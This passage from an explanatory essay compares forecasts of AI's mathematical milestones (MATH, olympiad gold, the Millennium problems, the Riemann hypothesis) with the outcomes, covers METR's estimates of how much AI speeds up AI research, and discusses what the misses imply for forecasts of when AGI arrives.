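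Other measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in an October filing that its engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but that doesn't mean its research runs 45 times faster. In a July analysis of earlier growth in code, METR (2026) tried to estimate how much the extra output helped researchers. One version, which assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gave a factor of 2.33 to 2.66. METR said even this could be too high, because AI may write wordier code or code that was never worth a person's time, and some researchers may produce code because they enjoy it. Staff surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

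Anthropic's public statements have moved towards METR's view. In August Anthropic said in a public document that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the speed-up exceeded twofold, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

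### From theorems to faster research

These findings are good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they suggest that mathematical skill plays only a small part. Claude models had long been better at software engineering than at mathematics when METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, and AI's most visible contribution there is code, so programming skill is the more likely cause. A similar assessment of OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, would help to test this. If mathematical skill matters most, OpenAI should have accelerated at least as much as Anthropic.

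AI research also includes many different jobs. Epoch AI lists more than sixty, in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A model may excel at the jobs that resemble mathematical problems, such as finding a faster algorithm, and still delay the rest. GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment is a small example. The model could solve nearly every Tier 4 problem, but it mistook its own setup error for a discovery about AI models. A laboratory that acted on such false discoveries would waste computing power.

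People who expect mathematics to lead to AGI by this route would therefore do better to follow measurements like METR's than to count famous theorems. Even if the rate of progress is confirmed to have doubled, the date remains uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs another 20 years of progress at the old rate. If the rate stayed at double, that would take ten years, which is not near-term. If the rate kept doubling every year, to four times the old rate in the second year and eight times in the third, it would take less than three and a half years. Expecting AGI soon therefore depends on the acceleration continuing and extending to the abilities that the benchmarks leave out.

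## Forecasts of mathematical milestones and of AGI

Simon and Newell's predictions of 1957 took about forty years to come true instead of ten, while Piet Hut's hundred-year forecast for Go was about eighty years too long. Since 2021, researchers have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress from hundreds of people. Most of the forecasts about mathematics predicted dates that were too late, some by decades. Nobody can tell yet whether the AGI forecasts from the same period are also too late.

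### The record in mathematics

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, including those on MATH, a set of school contest problems. Steinhardt's *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) reports that models improved on MATH much faster than the forecasters had predicted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI, as well as superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks 339 experts for forecasts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them.

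The Millennium Prize Problems in the table are the Clay prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | 52% on MATH in 2025 | 50.3% in mid-2022 |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
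| 2022 | Paul Christiano | Under 8% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 16% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | A problem like the Millennium problems solved in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Summer 2025 | LEAP experts | 20% chance of a Millennium problem by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026, prize undecided |
| Autumn 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 10% chance of another one by the end of the year | November 2026 |
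| October 2026 | Terence Tao | Riemann hypothesis in 2050 | November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | November 2026 |

One in ten events forecast at 10% should happen, so a single such event doesn't make the forecast wrong. But if the forecasts had been good overall, some of the surprises should have been in the opposite direction.

### MATH and the olympiad bet

When Steinhardt commissioned the forecasts, the best model solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, which already seemed very fast to Steinhardt. Models then scored 50.3%, reaching the level expected for 2025 three years early. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster complained that the website for entering forecasts had not allowed wide enough ranges, but thought that even with wider ranges, 50.3% would very likely have been above their 95th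 percentile.

Steinhardt's next forecast was much better. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH score for mid-2023 was at the 41st percentile of his prediction, so he had slightly overestimated progress. A survey taken around the time OpenAI announced o3 was even more accurate. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Both forecasts looked only about a year ahead and came soon after a jump in scores. Even short-range forecasts can miss, though. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January prediction about software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

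The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters underestimated AI's performance at the olympiad more than experts did. Yudkowsky and Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet on the same event, staking their credibility instead of money. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano proposed that each of them gain weight as a forecaster in proportion to the probability he had given to what happened. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's. Four years without one would raise Christiano's relative weight by a factor of only 92 / 84, or about 1.1.

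OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in the last year of the bet. Commenters disagreed about whether the result met the bet's exact terms, but Yudkowsky's forecast was closer to the outcome. Christiano had said beforehand that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much either way.

Christiano had also written in advance that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. ("Transformative" usually means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.) That would move the odds from 1/3 to 2/3, a likelihood ratio of 2. He would update in the same direction, but by less, if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. That is what happened in 2025, when neither model solved the sixth problem. The medal was therefore real but fairly modest evidence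 for transformative AI by 2040, by the standard he had set.

A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, predicted this outcome. Using the 2015 olympiad as an example, the commenter argued that an AI might score 35 points in a favourable year and still be far from solving a hard sixth problem in combinatorics. Both 2025 medals fit that description, although the commenter had imagined a program with specialised solvers rather than a language model.

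### The Millennium problems

The forecast in the table that was off by the most time comes from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd (2026) describes it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

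LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that a quarter of its experts gave at least a 50% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. The optimists often pointed out that mathematics is clearly structured and its results can be verified. They also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. The pessimists wrote that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

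OpenAI produced the Navier–Stokes proof about 20 months after Hassabis's statement, so he was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. Quanta Magazine reported the proof on 8 September 2026.

The LEAP forecasts are hard to score because a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Some of the low forecasts therefore reflect this rule as much as expectations about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% mainly because of the rule. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median. Under the question's exact wording, the experts' 10% for 2027 will probably turn out too high, since the institute can't accept a proof from September 2026 before September 2028.

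On the later question, superforecasters already knew about Navier–Stokes when they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Williams takes this figure from LEAP's thirteenth wave.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Metaculus forecast dates for the Riemann hypothesis moved earlier, but much too slowly. In November 2025, one estimate shown beside a question by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, was December 2059, from only 21 forecasters. The forecast on a separate question about the hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and was 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz warns that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. The median date for an AI to solve any Millennium problem on its own and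 have the proof published in a journal was also 2035, in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), with more than a quarter of the probability before 2030.

Tao gave the date of 2050 in conversation, about a month before the announcement according to Häggström, and it was not a worked-out forecast. Still, it shows that knowing the mathematics extremely well did not help him much in predicting the date. Claude helped to find the proof but also forecast its timing poorly. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being resolved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to consider that somebody might be asking because the hypothesis had already been resolved.

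After the proof, the prediction market price for a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low but the jump was an overreaction. A proof of one theorem is better evidence about whether another will be proved than about AGI, and people found it hard to judge how much to update their forecasts even for another theorem.

### AGI dates over the same period

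LEAP asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

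The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, so the overall chance by then is about 0.8 × 25% = 20%. The overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people. A typical expert therefore thought AGI of this kind was quite unlikely within five years.

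The definition explains some of the distance. A system could be an AGI in the everyday sense and still fail this test because it fell short in one occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to succeed. Even a perfect artificial mathematician would bring that date forward only if the same progress reached the jobs where AI is weakest.

The survey also closed nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so its medians can't reflect experts' reactions to the research results of 2026. It did come after the olympiad medals and the rapid rise in FrontierMath scores, and the panel's wider expectations changed only a little over that period. LEAP asked in summer 2025 and again in this survey how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people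 who answered both times, the average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, revised its dates for different reasons. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events the scenario places at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen about 32 months after publication (21 / 0.65), in late 2027. Events it places at the end of 2027 would move from 33 months after publication to about 51, or mid-2029.

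In July they raised their estimate to about 75%. By the same arithmetic, the process would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. They had warned in February that this simple calculation probably gave dates that were too early, because they expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, before counting any speed-up from AI doing research. Their dates had moved later and then part of the way back, and they attributed this to the overall pace of progress and the resources behind it, not to particular theorems.

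### Whether the misses should move AGI dates

People often used the same reasoning to forecast mathematics and AGI. Mayland's estimate for the Millennium problems depended partly on how soon he expected AGI. Several LEAP pessimists wrote that language models would need "entirely new architectures", or that pattern matching could not extend to deep creativity. Either limitation, if real, would have delayed AGI as well as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Anyone who thought AGI was far off because language models couldn't do original mathematics should now expect it sooner.

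Todd's explanation of his own errors supports the same conclusion. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. He also expected benchmark scores to keep rising by the same number of points. On the curve that scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that adds another two points after a gain of two will be far too low. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Neither mistake is specific to mathematics, so correcting them should also change forecasts for other kinds of work.

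How much to change an AGI date depends on how much of the error the two kinds of forecast share. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected to wait about 29 years for AI to solve a Millennium-type problem, and the wait was about 1.75 years, so they were off by a factor of 17. LEAP's 2050 implies a wait of 24 years for AGI. Suppose forecasters typically misjudge both waits by factors of similar size, with no general tendency to be too slow or too fast, and let r be the correlation between the logarithms of those factors. The best correction is then to divide the AGI wait by 17ʳ:

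| Correlation r | Divide the wait by | Corrected wait | AGI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 24 years | 2050 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 18 years | 2044 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 10 years | 2036 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 4 years | 2030 |
| 1 | 17 | 1.4 years | 2027 |

The correlations are invented, and the two surveys asked different people. The calculation still shows that the disagreement is about how strong the correlation is. Even a weak correlation should move the AGI date by several years, but the central estimate falls within five years only if r is above about 0.55.

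The main reason to choose a low value is that mathematics was unusually easy to train for. LEAP's optimists had given that as a reason for their forecasts, so they were right about the Millennium problems partly because of an advantage that most other work lacks. Programming shares this advantage, and forecasters underestimated progress there too. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33%, or five problems out of 15, almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. With so few problems, the exact score means little, but it came about five years earlier than forecast.

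Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. These outcomes depend on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so they are an imperfect guide to AGI. Still, multiplying every forecast by the error in mathematics, the most striking miss, would have badly overcorrected the economic forecasts.

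The 2022 tournament gives another reason for caution about revising AGI forecasts. Participants who did well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 did not hold systematically different views about long-term risks from those who did badly, so one can't find the right AGI date by asking whoever was best at predicting benchmarks. But this is a weaker reason to leave the forecasts unchanged than it may seem. The long-term questions were mainly about catastrophes, and if nearly all participants underestimated the pace of AI progress, comparing them with each other can't reveal that error.

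*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, written after GPT-4 came out, suggested that little else fundamental would remain once AI could beat people at mathematics. The bettor won but was too confident about AI's other abilities, since the best models still make errors of judgement in ordinary office work.

Some forecasts, mostly by company leaders, were too optimistic. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly off, and that someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than occurred, although it underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd suspects that his own median forecast, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026,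 may have been too optimistic.

Leaders may have forecast well because they could see unreleased models, which helps with predicting the next six months. Seeing those models helps much less with predicting AGI, because the hard part may be work that no laboratory has yet learned to train models to do. If Todd's rule also applied to AGI, a leader's promise of AGI in two years would mean two to six years, but 18 months of results can't test whether it applies.
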